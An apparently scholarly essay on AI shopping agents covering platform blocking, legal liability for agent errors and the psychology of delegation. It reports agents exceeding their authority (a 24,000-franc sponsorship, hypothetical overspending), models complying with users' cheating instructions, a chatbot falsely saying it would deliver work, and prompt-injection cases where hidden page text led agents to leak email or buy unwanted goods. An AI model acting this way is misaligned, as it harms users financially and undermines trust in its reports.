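The Ninth Circuit added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On September 20, Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's assistant, and users saw a message that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which go into secure storage.

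Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data from LinkedIn was not access without authorisation under the CFAA. But as Ropes & Gray recount, a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction.

A ban in the terms has practical weaknesses. The people who have agreed to Amazon's terms are its customers, and it has little commercial reason to sue them for buying things. Amazon could close their accounts, but it would lose their orders. A claim against the developer needs some further basis, such as an agreement with the developer or a tort. Most customers have presumably never read the ban. A system that opens a new account for its user might also click "I agree" on terms that forbid it to use the site.

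Technical blocking is quicker than any lawsuit, but only if the site can recognise the system, which is why the companies fight over identification.

### Whether users may delegate access to their accounts

The Ninth Circuit decided that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon at all, and so avoided the more general question of whether a customer may let someone else use their account when the site objects. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026), posted on Eric Goldman's blog before the ruling, presents the customer's side, which is that someone who may log in and buy a toaster should be able to save time by having software do it.

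Perplexity made a similar argument when Amazon sued. It accused Amazon of not believing in people's right to have an assistant or employee act for them, as Customer Experience Dive reports. Executives already have assistants who deal with websites, and Educated Guesswork suggests that software could offer something similar to people who can't afford one. It also cites a principle from web standards organisations that a browser should put the user's needs first. Amazon's page serves Amazon and its advertisers as well as the customer.

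The public also has an interest in the case, because a broad reading of the hacking laws could make it risky to investigate a platform without its consent. Journalists and researchers use tools that depend on access to volunteers' accounts, according to a brief in the case described by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

However, an account is partly the site's property. *Power Ventures* compared this to a safe deposit box. A customer may lend a friend the key, but the bank can ban the friend from the building if he arrives with a shotgun. During the Perplexity appeal, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to a report on Stockopedia. He used a similar image, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity enters.

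The shotgun comparison is unfair when applied to a program that orders toasters, but AI systems do bring some risks of their own. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave in which a Comet user asked for a summary of a Reddit page. Hidden instructions on the page led the system to hand over email from the user's Gmail and access to their Perplexity account. A shop could reasonably refuse a system with such a flaw. But the flaw may not explain Amazon's position, since ordinary browsers also have security flaws and Amazon doesn't generally sue their makers.

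Amazon also compares shopping systems to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But a delivery app usually shows the restaurant's menu to the app's own customers, while the Assistant works for someone who already has an Amazon account. A personal shopper may be a closer comparison, though a physical shop could turn away a personal shopper too.

Orin Kerr, a specialist in computer crime law, proposes in *AI Agents and the CFAA* that someone given the password to another person's account shares that person's authorisation only when acting as their agent. Under this test, the agent in Comet's case would be Perplexity, not the software. Perplexity is a company that can consent and owe duties, so the test avoids the main objection to using agency law for AI. The loyalty problem would also have a practical consequence, because a developer that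 used customers' accounts for its own purposes would lose the protection of their permission.

Congress could settle the matter by statute. The Regulatory Review reports that Senator Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would create a federal framework for consumer-facing systems. Its full name refers to access, gatekeepers and "nondiscriminatory transfer", so it seems to be aimed partly at platforms that exclude rival systems. A sensible rule might let customers delegate anything they may do themselves, require the system to identify itself, and allow a site to refuse it only for a specific reason, such as a security flaw. If systems had to identify themselves but sites could refuse them for any reason, the rule would mostly help sites keep competitors out.

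### Whether the law has accepted the reversal claim

Courts and tribunals have so far rejected the reversal claim as a rule about responsibility. The Canadian tribunal attributed the chatbot's words to the airline, and the Ninth Circuit attributed the Assistant's visits to the user. During the appeal, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, but the court decided the case without answering that question.

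Both decisions are consistent with software choosing the means. The Ninth Circuit accepted that instructions from Perplexity's servers guided the Assistant around Amazon's site, and held only that this didn't make Perplexity the one who entered the site. The law can attribute an act to a person who didn't actually choose it, as when a company is held responsible for a clerk's mistake.

The ruling leaves room for courts to stop treating the user as the one who acts if systems become more autonomous. Courts would then probably treat the developer as the one who acts, rather than the system itself, because the developer's servers would be doing more of the work.

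## Who bears the loss when the system gets it wrong

Even if a court treats a purchase as the user's own act, the user may not end up paying for it. The user might be able to undo the contract with the seller, get the money back through a bank or card company, or recover it from the developer. Because each route has its own rules, a user who fails on one may still succeed on another.

Three variants of the holiday booking show how the rules work:

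- In the wrong-month case, the user wants to travel in July but types "June", and the system books a non-refundable June package for $2,700.
- In the overspending case, the user types the $3,000 limit correctly, but the system treats it as excluding taxes and fees and pays $3,900.
- In the hostile-page case, the system opens a travel blog that contains hidden instructions and spends $2,800 on a camera instead of a holiday.

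### When a mistake undoes a contract

A contract is usually still binding when one side makes a mistake, because the other side had no way of knowing about it. Courts in England and Singapore make an exception if the mistake concerns a term of the contract and the other side knew about it. For example, if a seller quotes a price per pound but means per piece, a buyer who realises this can't hold the seller to the quoted price.

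American law makes it somewhat easier to escape a contract because of a mistake. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a party can do so if the mistake was about a basic assumption, had a serious effect on the deal, and wasn't a risk that party bore. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

The wrong-month case fails under both approaches. Plenty of people travel in June, so nothing about the order would have alerted the travel site.

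The overspending case is harder, because the user made no error and the system did. The leading judgment on mistakes in contracts between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing orders on it through a program of its own. B2C2 was a trading firm whose program also bought and sold there. In April 2017 the following happened:

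1. Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own program, which lost access to prices on other exchanges. The orders on Quoine's exchange gradually thinned out.
2. With few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether (a cryptocurrency) might not be able to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.
3. The best available price was B2C2's. Its director had written in a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, so that the program would have a number to work with if the exchange had no usable orders. The market price was about 0.04.

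In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

The court held by four to one that the trades were binding. According to the majority, the two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail, but this was not a mistake about a term of the contract, and both programs had worked as their programmers intended. The majority compared this to a case in which B lies to A, and A therefore accepts an offer from C, who knows nothing about the lie. A is still bound to C.

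No one at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew from the time of programming until the contract formed. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to protect his firm against unexpected events.

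Jonathan Mance, who dissented, called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and thought it artificial to ask what a programmer had foreseen months earlier. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. B2C2's own director thought something had gone wrong, and emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since no third party had relied on them and returning the bitcoin was easy.

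Mance's approach seems fairer for a price 250 times the market rate, but neither approach helps the user who spent $3,900. Anyone at the travel site who looked at the order would have seen an ordinary sale. The user's mistake was also much like the one in *Quoine*, since it was about how the user's own software would behave. An American court could call the $3,000 limit a basic assumption, but the user would still have to show that the site had reason to know of it, or that a $900 overspend makes the contract unconscionable.

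In the hostile-page case, it matters who wrote the hidden text. If the camera shop wrote it, the shop caused the mistake and knew about it, so the user can almost certainly undo the purchase. If an unrelated blogger wrote it to earn a commission, the shop is in C's position and the majority's reasoning favours the shop.

It's unclear how well the majority's test works for language models. The judges stressed that both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so they could trace a trade back to a programmer's decision. But nobody at the developer decided that this system would leave taxes out of this budget. The engineers probably know that such errors happen, which is very different from knowing about a particular one. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to change for software that "could be said to have a mind of its own".

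The test could also count against users. Suppose a travel site accidentally lists a $2,700 package for $27 and the system buys it at once. If the developer had designed the system to hunt for pricing errors, the site could argue that the design shows exactly the knowledge that B2C2's programmer lacked. (The court would also have to decide whether the developer's knowledge counts as the user's.)

### Rules for errors made online

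Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent avoid the error's effect if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The drafters had in mind someone who orders 1,000 widgets instead of 100 on a site without a confirmation screen. When individuals discover the error, they must promptly tell the other side and follow reasonable instructions for returning anything they received, and they must not have benefited from it. The parties can't contract out of this rule.

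Lawyers disagree about whether the rule covers errors by the buyer's own system. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says the rule lets individuals avoid purchases made by AI systems that gave them no chance to correct an error. The official comment to the Act, however, limits the rule to human errors and leaves a "system error" to the ordinary law of mistake, or to any security procedure the two sides have agreed on.

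The comment is the better guide to what the drafters meant, so the $3,900 booking probably falls outside the rule. The wrong month was a human error, but the user made it while dealing with their own system, and the rule covers errors made in dealing with someone else's. The assistant arguably belongs to the developer, but on that view the user would have to notify the developer, which didn't sell the holiday. The broad reading works best when the seller supplies the assistant.

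The travel site could also say that it did provide an opportunity to correct the error. Its checkout probably showed the dates and the total before payment, and the system clicked past them.

A less familiar part of section 10 might be more useful to a user whose system overspends. If two parties agree to use a security procedure that detects errors, and only one of them uses it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by using it. Suppose the travel site had agreed to check each order against the user's signed mandate, but skipped the check. The user could argue that the site should bear the consequences. This argument might fail, because section 10 covers errors in transmission between the parties, and this error arose before the system sent anything to the site.

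UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting deals with system errors directly, in an optional article on unexpected actions. Under article 8, the seller can't rely on a system's action if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action
- the seller knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

The article covers programming errors, interference by third parties, and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result. It doesn't cover a person's own typing errors, such as entering the wrong month. A court can use it to strike out a single term or a whole contract, so it might help with the discount club.

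For the $3,900 booking, the second condition is the main obstacle, because the site had no reason to suspect anything unless it had seen the limit. The first could also be hard to meet, because developers commonly warn that their systems make mistakes, and a seller could argue that a user who has read such a warning should expect some. If courts accepted that argument for every kind of error, the article would be nearly useless, so they would probably have to ask whether this particular error was foreseeable. The parties can also agree to exclude article 8, and a travel site might include that exclusion in its standard terms.

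The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, published model rules on "digital assistants" in May 2025 that would go further to protect consumers. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes article 22, which limits how far an assistant's actions count as the consumer's if the assistant departs from what one could reasonably expect. Article 6 requires the supplier to let the consumer confirm or object to the assistant's actions. Another rule requires suppliers to warn users about trading partners that the suppliers know to be a problem, which could matter for a site with a record of planting hidden instructions.

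Article 22 would probably protect the user who spent $3,900. But the travel site did nothing wrong either, and at the webinar the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether the rule was fair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* also covers suppliers' liability to third parties. If a travel site could recover its loss from the assistant's supplier, the loss would fall on the company best able to prevent it.

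Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, praised the project but warned that some of its obligations might be too rigid and could harm innovation. The rules are non-binding proposals.

### Withdrawing without a reason

European consumers can often avoid arguing about mistakes. The Consumer Rights Directive gives them 14 days to withdraw from most contracts made at a distance, as Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* notes, and they don't have to give a reason. Since June 2026, sellers have also had to provide a withdrawal function on the website or app where the consumer made the contract.

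The right doesn't cover the holiday, however. The directive excludes package holidays and passenger transport, and makes an exception for hotel rooms booked for specific dates. A hotel that got a room back two weeks later might not be able to resell it. Under separate European rules, a traveller can cancel a package before it starts, but the organiser may charge an appropriate fee, which could be most of the price.

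The camera, by contrast, is ordinary goods, so the user can send it back within 14 days and get a refund from the shop, whoever wrote the hidden text. The discount club is a service, so the user could probably leave it within 14 days as well, though they might owe a small amount for any days they had asked to use it.

Buyers in the United States have no general right to withdraw from an online purchase. A federal rule requires airlines to let passengers either hold a fare or cancel without penalty for 24 hours if they book at least a week before departure, but it applies only to bookings made directly with the airline. Many shops accept returns anyway, so an American user might still be able to return the camera.

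### Getting the money back through the bank

Banks and card companies must refund many payments that the customer didn't authorise. But the legal definitions of "unauthorised" are narrower than the everyday meaning, so they may not cover a $3,900 payment made under a $3,000 limit, or even the $900 excess.

For debit cards and bank accounts in the United States, Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one initiated by a person other than the consumer, without actual authority and without benefit to the consumer. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or code, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, for example, the consumer is fully liable when a relative or co-worker who was given the card or code goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

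A bank could apply this to an AI system in two ways. If the system is a tool, the consumer initiated the payment. If the developer counts as the person who initiated it, the consumer had given the developer access. Either way, the bank doesn't have to refund the $3,900.

Federal law caps a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but a payment isn't unauthorised if the person who made it had apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot use its fuel card for certain flights, and he charged about $89,000 to it for other flights. A federal appeals court held the company liable because giving him the card had made it look as though he was allowed to use it. A user who connects a card to an AI system without telling the card company about any limit is in a similar position.

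Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, a payment provider must normally refund a payment by the end of the next business day if the payer didn't consent to it in the form agreed with the provider. The payer bears at most €50 of the loss, and sometimes nothing, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A record that someone used the right credentials doesn't necessarily prove that the payer consented.

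This seems better for the user, but the result depends on where they set the limit. If they only typed it into a chat with the assistant, the bank never agreed to enforce it and can say that it received consent in the usual form. If they set it in the wallet, and the wallet company agreed to refuse anything above $3,000, a $3,900 payment falls outside the agreed consent. An American user would also have a good argument in that situation, because Regulation E lets consumers dispute incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones.

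European customers can also ask for a refund of some authorised payments made through the seller if the authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. They have eight weeks to ask. The rule suits hotel and car-hire bills, where people leave card details before anyone knows the total. A user could argue that "under $3,000" was an authorisation of this kind, but the bank would probably reply that the system approved exactly $3,900 at the checkout.

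European law also generally requires the customer to approve an online payment with two separate proofs of identity, tied to the amount and the payee. When a bank asks for this, the user sees "$3,900" on their phone before the payment goes through. This approval step is inconvenient for anyone who wants a system to shop overnight, but it would prevent the overspending and probably the camera purchase. It would help less with the booking for the wrong month, because the approval screen might not show the travel dates.

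The hostile page is the hardest case for these rules. If the hidden text had led the system to reveal the card number and a thief had used it, the thief's purchases would be unauthorised in the ordinary sense. But in the camera example, the system itself made the payment, using access the user had given it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar problem in a government office, where a system follows a planted instruction and, without exceeding its permissions, pays a refund to someone who isn't entitled to it.

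Regulators have taken up related problems. In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying Regulation E to some newer kinds of digital payment, but it withdrew the proposal in May. In November 2025 the European Parliament and the EU's member states provisionally agreed on new payment rules under which providers must refund customers tricked by fraudsters posing as their bank. That protection would not obviously apply to hidden text on a travel blog, which deceives software rather than a customer and doesn't impersonate a bank.

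Card networks also have a dispute procedure, called a chargeback, which can help when goods never arrive or aren't as described. But the June package and the $3,900 package would both be as described. A chargeback also doesn't cancel the contract, so a seller who loses one can still sue for the price.

### Claims against the developer

If the contract stands and the bank won't refund the money, the user can try to recover the loss from the developer. The overspending case looks promising because the developer's product failed to follow a clear instruction. The loss might be as little as the extra $900 if the user takes the holiday, or as much as $3,900 if they can't go.

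The user's contract with the developer may make it hard to recover the loss from the developer. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that companies use disclaimers to make users responsible for purchases, though it notes that a court might refuse to enforce a disclaimer that makes the user responsible for everything. In the European Union, digital services must perform as consumers can reasonably expect, and the standard remedies are to fix the service, reduce its price or end the contract. A discount on a $20 subscription would cover little of a $900 loss. Whether the user can also claim damages depends on national law.

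Tort law, which covers wrongs outside contract, may not help the user much. A user could claim that the developer was negligent in selling a system that doesn't check the total against the limit, but courts often refuse to award purely financial losses in negligence. If the user instead claimed that the system was a defective product, they might not have to prove carelessness, but American product liability mainly covers injury and damage to other property. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for the cost of an expensive holiday.

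The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims about AI. In February 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing the proposal.

A California law approved in October 2025, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new right to sue, but it does mean that a user whose system harms somebody else can't blame the software's autonomy any more than its developer can.

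*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes dividing responsibility between users and developers by examining how they interacted with the system. One of its examples closely resembles the overspending case. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI system to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

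Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction. In pure tool use, a person controls each step and ordinary product law applies. In collaboration, a person and a system share the planning, for example when the user sets the goal and the system picks the means. In autonomous drift, the system replaces the user's goal with something else. A court would classify the harmful step, not the whole incident, by asking four questions about the system's log:

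1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the system's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Was it a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one, taken without confirmation?

The $3,900 package is still a means to a holiday, so it counts as collaboration with an unauthorised step. Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and doesn't control how the work is done. Liability would tend to fall on the developer if it failed to provide spending caps or confirmation requests. The camera has no sensible connection to the holiday, so it would probably be drift. Yao compares drift to an employee who abandons the job for a "frolic" of their own, and would hold the developer strictly liable for a design that allowed it. (None of Yao's examples involves an attacker, whom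 the user could also sue if anyone could find them.)

The wrong month was the user's error, but under this scheme the developer could share the blame. A non-refundable $2,700 payment is arguably high-risk, and Yao would require the system to describe such a step and get confirmation first. A message saying "June 12 to 19, no refunds", which the system never sent, might well have alerted the user to the mistake. This reasoning would not apply if the user had knowingly switched confirmations off.

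Yao's legal comparisons are weaker than the sorting questions. The independent-contractor rule determines who pays when a contractor injures someone. It doesn't determine whether Heyneman owed the sponsorship money, which depends on contract law and authority. The scheme also doesn't remove the obstacles to recovering purely financial losses in tort. It is probably more useful for cases like another of Yao's examples, where a system published a personal attack on a software maintainer.

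The four questions would still help a court see where a purchase went wrong, provided a reliable log exists. The developer usually controls the log and is the likely defendant, so Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a developer whose records are missing or incomplete. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the scheme against actual judgments.

Kolt raises a different worry about rules that depend on control, recounted in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026): if people are liable only for systems they control, an operator could escape liability by failing to control its system. Yao's scheme partly avoids this by treating missing controls as a defect in the developer's design. *Law at the Speed of AI* would instead require every system to be registered to a responsible person before it could do business. The user would then know whom to sue, though they might still lose.

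The table assumes that the user is a consumer and that the seller is honest unless it says otherwise.

| Variant | Who probably bears the loss | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong month | The user | High, though Yao's scheme would give the developer a share |
| $3,900 spent, with the limit only in the chat | The user, who may have a claim against the developer | Fairly high that the seller and the bank keep the money; low that the developer pays |
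| $3,900 spent, despite a limit the wallet company agreed to enforce | The wallet company | Fairly high |
| Camera bought, hidden text written by the shop | The shop, if the user can find it and make it pay | High in law, lower in practice |
| Camera bought, hidden text written by an outsider, in the EU | The shop, which must take the camera back within 14 days | High |
| Camera bought, hidden text written by an outsider, in the US | The user, unless the shop accepts returns or the developer pays | Moderate |

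## What delegation does to the person who delegates

People who delegate to an AI system may feel less in control, behave less honestly, become worse at supervising the system, or give up something they enjoyed doing. These effects are harder to measure than the money lost when a system overspends. One effect can occur without another, since someone could feel entirely in control and still supervise the system badly. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

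### Feeling in control

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Psychologists commonly measure it in two ways. One is to ask people to rate, on a numerical scale, how much they caused something. The other uses the perceived gap between a key press and the tone that follows. People tend to perceive this gap as shorter than it was when they press the key voluntarily, but not when the movement is involuntary. Researchers call this effect intentional binding, and many treat a shorter perceived gap as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

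Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures to study automation. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, supervised a simulated flight and had to avoid other traffic. The software always detected the conflict, but the rest of the work varied:

1. The participant chose a new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to engage it.
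2. The software chose the heading, and the participant dialled it in and pressed the button.
3. The software chose the heading and dialled it in, and the participant only pressed the button.
4. The software did everything while the participant watched.

Between 0.75 and 2.25 seconds later, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. The more the software did, the longer participants judged this delay to be, and the lower they rated their own part in avoiding the conflict. (At the shortest delay, automation had no significant effect on the time estimates.)

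The first three arrangements are the most relevant to shopping, because the participant pressed the same button in each. Approving a purchase in a wallet is much like the third. The experiment suggests that people feel less in control when they approve a choice than when they make it. However, the experiment was small, with only nine trials per person at each level.

The perceived gap is also a less direct measure than it seemed in 2012. Toida (2026), in *Forced Yet Free*, notes that later experiments found the gap also seems shorter when a mechanical device causes the event, and that voluntary and passive movements don't always differ in this effect. The effect may therefore show that people perceive a causal link, whether or not they feel that they are acting. Berberian and colleagues' result doesn't depend on the perceived gap alone, because their ratings support the same conclusion as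 their time estimates.

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied something closer to delegation in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. In the second of their two experiments, 50 people played a simple online game. They pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a character moved that way and won or lost points. Participants chose the direction when they used the arrow keys, but the computer chose at random when they pressed the space bar.

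Participants perceived the gap between the keypress and the voice as shorter than it was, but not the gap between the voice and the movement. Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel agency over the computer's response to an instruction but not over the final outcome. Being able to choose the direction didn't change how participants perceived either gap. When asked, though, they mostly said they had caused the movement if they had picked the direction, and mostly said they hadn't if they had pressed the space bar.

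So a user who names a particular hotel might judge the booking to be their own doing without feeling this strongly at the time, while a user who asks for "a holiday" might neither judge nor feel it to be their own doing. This extrapolates a long way from a game in which each gap lasted less than a second. The second gap also began with the computer's voice rather than with the participant's own action, which could explain part of the difference.

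People can also feel that they chose freely when they didn't. Toida's main example is forcing, in which a magician steers a spectator towards one card while the spectator feels that the choice was their own. Toida separates agency over the decision, the action and the outcome, and we can't infer one from a measure of another. A user who picks from three packages shortlisted by the system may feel entirely in charge, even if the developer's commissions determined the shortlist.

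### When the system starts

A system that starts work unasked comes closest to a full reversal. Sarraf and Iden (2026), in *Agency Over Time*, describe a four-week experiment on how this feels to the user. Participants do a consulting task with an AI writing assistant. Either the participant or the assistant starts each interaction, and participants have either a lot of power to steer the assistant or a little. Sarraf and Iden expect people to feel more agency when they start the interaction themselves, and expect the power to steer to make up for some of the loss when they don't. They have published the design and these hypotheses, but no results.

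In a related experiment, Harari and Amir (2025, *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*) gave 761 American workers a written scenario about preparing a client presentation. In some versions the worker asked for help, and in others ChatGPT or a colleague offered it unasked. Unrequested help made people feel that their competence and independence were under threat, which made them less willing to accept it. In a follow-up with 571 people, it made no significant difference whether the AI offered help or went ahead without asking. These were imagined situations at work, where being seen to need help can be embarrassing. Few people would feel insulted if an AI booked a hotel for them without being asked, though they might object for other reasons.

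*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) found that people who received help automatically on a timer, under settings they had chosen, reported no loss of agency. This fits Sarraf and Iden's hypothesis about steering. It is also encouraging for standing permissions, provided the user actually sets the terms.

### Honesty

Delegation can also change how people treat others. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls and received one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six every time paid 60 cents, while reporting the truth paid 35. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways.

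| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Entered each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were nearly the same. This makes it unlikely that people cheated only because the experimenters had made them delegate.

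Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the program and avoid thinking about it, whereas writing "if the roll is 1, report 6" makes them face that they are lying. A traveller who would never claim a student discount they weren't entitled to might similarly tell a system to "get the lowest fare you can" and not ask how.

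The 15% figure probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because only the extreme "accuracy" setting counted as honest and a person who moved the dial by one notch counted as a partial cheat. The main findings still held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead. Their theory didn't predict the drop from 95% to 75% with explicit rules, and it explains that drop less well because a rule leaves nothing vague. Perhaps it is easier to write a dishonest rule once than to misreport a number on the screen.

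Most users instruct shopping systems in ordinary language, and the results for such instructions are less alarming. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI system, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. People did not request significantly more cheating from the AI than from the human. In a similar experiment on tax, the difference was significant but small. Participants intended the AI to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%.

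The larger difference was in how often human and AI assistants obeyed. Human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although they lost money by refusing. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98%, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions, but somebody would have to write one for each kind of task. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may refuse more often. Still, the figures suggest that people who replace a human assistant with an AI lose much of the chance that the assistant will refuse to cheat.

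Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Deciding in advance might help there, because a program instructed to contribute will keep doing so when a person might lose their nerve halfway through.

### Supervision and skill

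*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI systems erodes the abilities that supervision requires. It starts from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". When a machine handles the routine cases, its operator gets less practice and pays less attention, and so is least prepared for the rare case that the machine can't handle.

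AI systems add a feedback loop that the machines Bainbridge wrote about didn't have. Developers often train and evaluate models using people's approvals, and a tired supervisor tends to approve plans that are confidently worded and easy to skim. Training on those approvals could produce more such plans, which would make careful supervision even harder.

This is an argument built on other people's research, and Mitchell and colleagues didn't measure anything themselves. The evidence they cite is of several kinds:

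- Decades of research on automation found that people lose track of what a system is doing when they only monitor it.
- Experienced programmers who supervise coding systems take shortcuts, such as treating the system's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.
- Users report that they find it hard to stay attentive and that they approve requests without reading them.
- An early study using EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain, found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

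The first three are good evidence that people supervise badly while using these systems, but they don't show that people lose the ability to supervise. Someone who approves bookings without reading them may still be able to check them. The EEG result is about writing essays, and weaker connectivity during a task doesn't show that a person has become worse at it. A direct test would measure how many errors the same people catch before and after months of supervising an AI system, preferably with a comparison group that keeps doing the work by hand.

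Inattention would matter even if the user lost no skill. In the earlier example of a $2,700 package, asking for approval was worth $27 because the user caught half of the useless bookings. If the user caught only one in ten, asking would be worth $5.40, and if the user caught fewer than about one in 27, it would be worth less than $2 of the user's time.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, mostly for workplaces. The last column of the table applies them to someone who books holidays.

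| Remedy | Example | For a person booking holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Useful friction | Record a view before seeing the system's recommendation | Write down an acceptable price and refund terms first |
| Choosing what people review | Let software check whatever needs no judgement | Block recurring charges with a fixed rule |
| Monitoring the supervisor | Plant known errors and see who catches them | Only the developer could do this |
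| Training and practice | Do the task regularly without AI | Book an occasional trip by hand |
| Scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation | Review purchases at a quiet time |
| Role design | Don't let people approve what they profit from | Little use, since the buyer is also the supervisor |

They acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that stop them from relying too much on AI. They also reply to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agentic system takes actions that the user must authorise while it works. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The experienced programmers in Anthropic's data, who approved fewer actions individually but interrupted more often, may have done so.

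Forgetting how to do some tasks, such as comparing baggage fees, is little loss to most people. It is more serious if it leaves them unable to judge the result, for example because they no longer know roughly what a week in Lisbon should cost.

### What people gain

The case for delegation is that it lets people do things they otherwise couldn't. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily users of AI chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Participants most often felt more capable. A parent in Singapore felt better able to judge the specialists treating a son with autism, and a German flight attendant credited AI with helping her become a DJ. Another participant used the time she saved to take two-hour lunches with her colleagues.

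All of these people had chosen to use AI every day, so the sample excludes those who tried it and stopped. In the spring of 2025, they mainly used chatbots, which leave more for the user to do than systems that act for them. Beacock and colleagues, four of whom worked at Google, warn that feeling more capable may not lead to lasting ability or power. For hours, one business owner's chatbot replied that it would produce an investor presentation, but it never did. She kept using it because she felt that it had helped her so much overall. Several participants feared becoming dependent, including one who caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum.

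People can regard a result as their own even when they needed AI's help to produce it. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like theirs and one that didn't. For the task that felt like theirs, only 42% were sure they could have done it without AI, compared with 63% for the other task. Two respondents who had long wanted to make illustrated books, but couldn't draw, felt strongly that the results were theirs. Merely approving what the AI produced reduced people's sense of ownership. One respondent described this as being "in the loop" but not "in charge."

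The survey had only 52 complete responses, largely from the researchers' own networks, so the percentages are rough. But the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that directing the work matters most, whether or not the person could have done it themselves.

Some people delegate tasks they couldn't easily do themselves. Someone who can't see a checkout page, or finds typing painful, may otherwise have to tell a relative where they want to go and what they can afford, and ask the relative to book the holiday. A system that handles the website could give this person more control over the trip, even though it makes as many choices and takes as many actions as it does for anyone else. Much the same is true of a carer who has ten free minutes a day.

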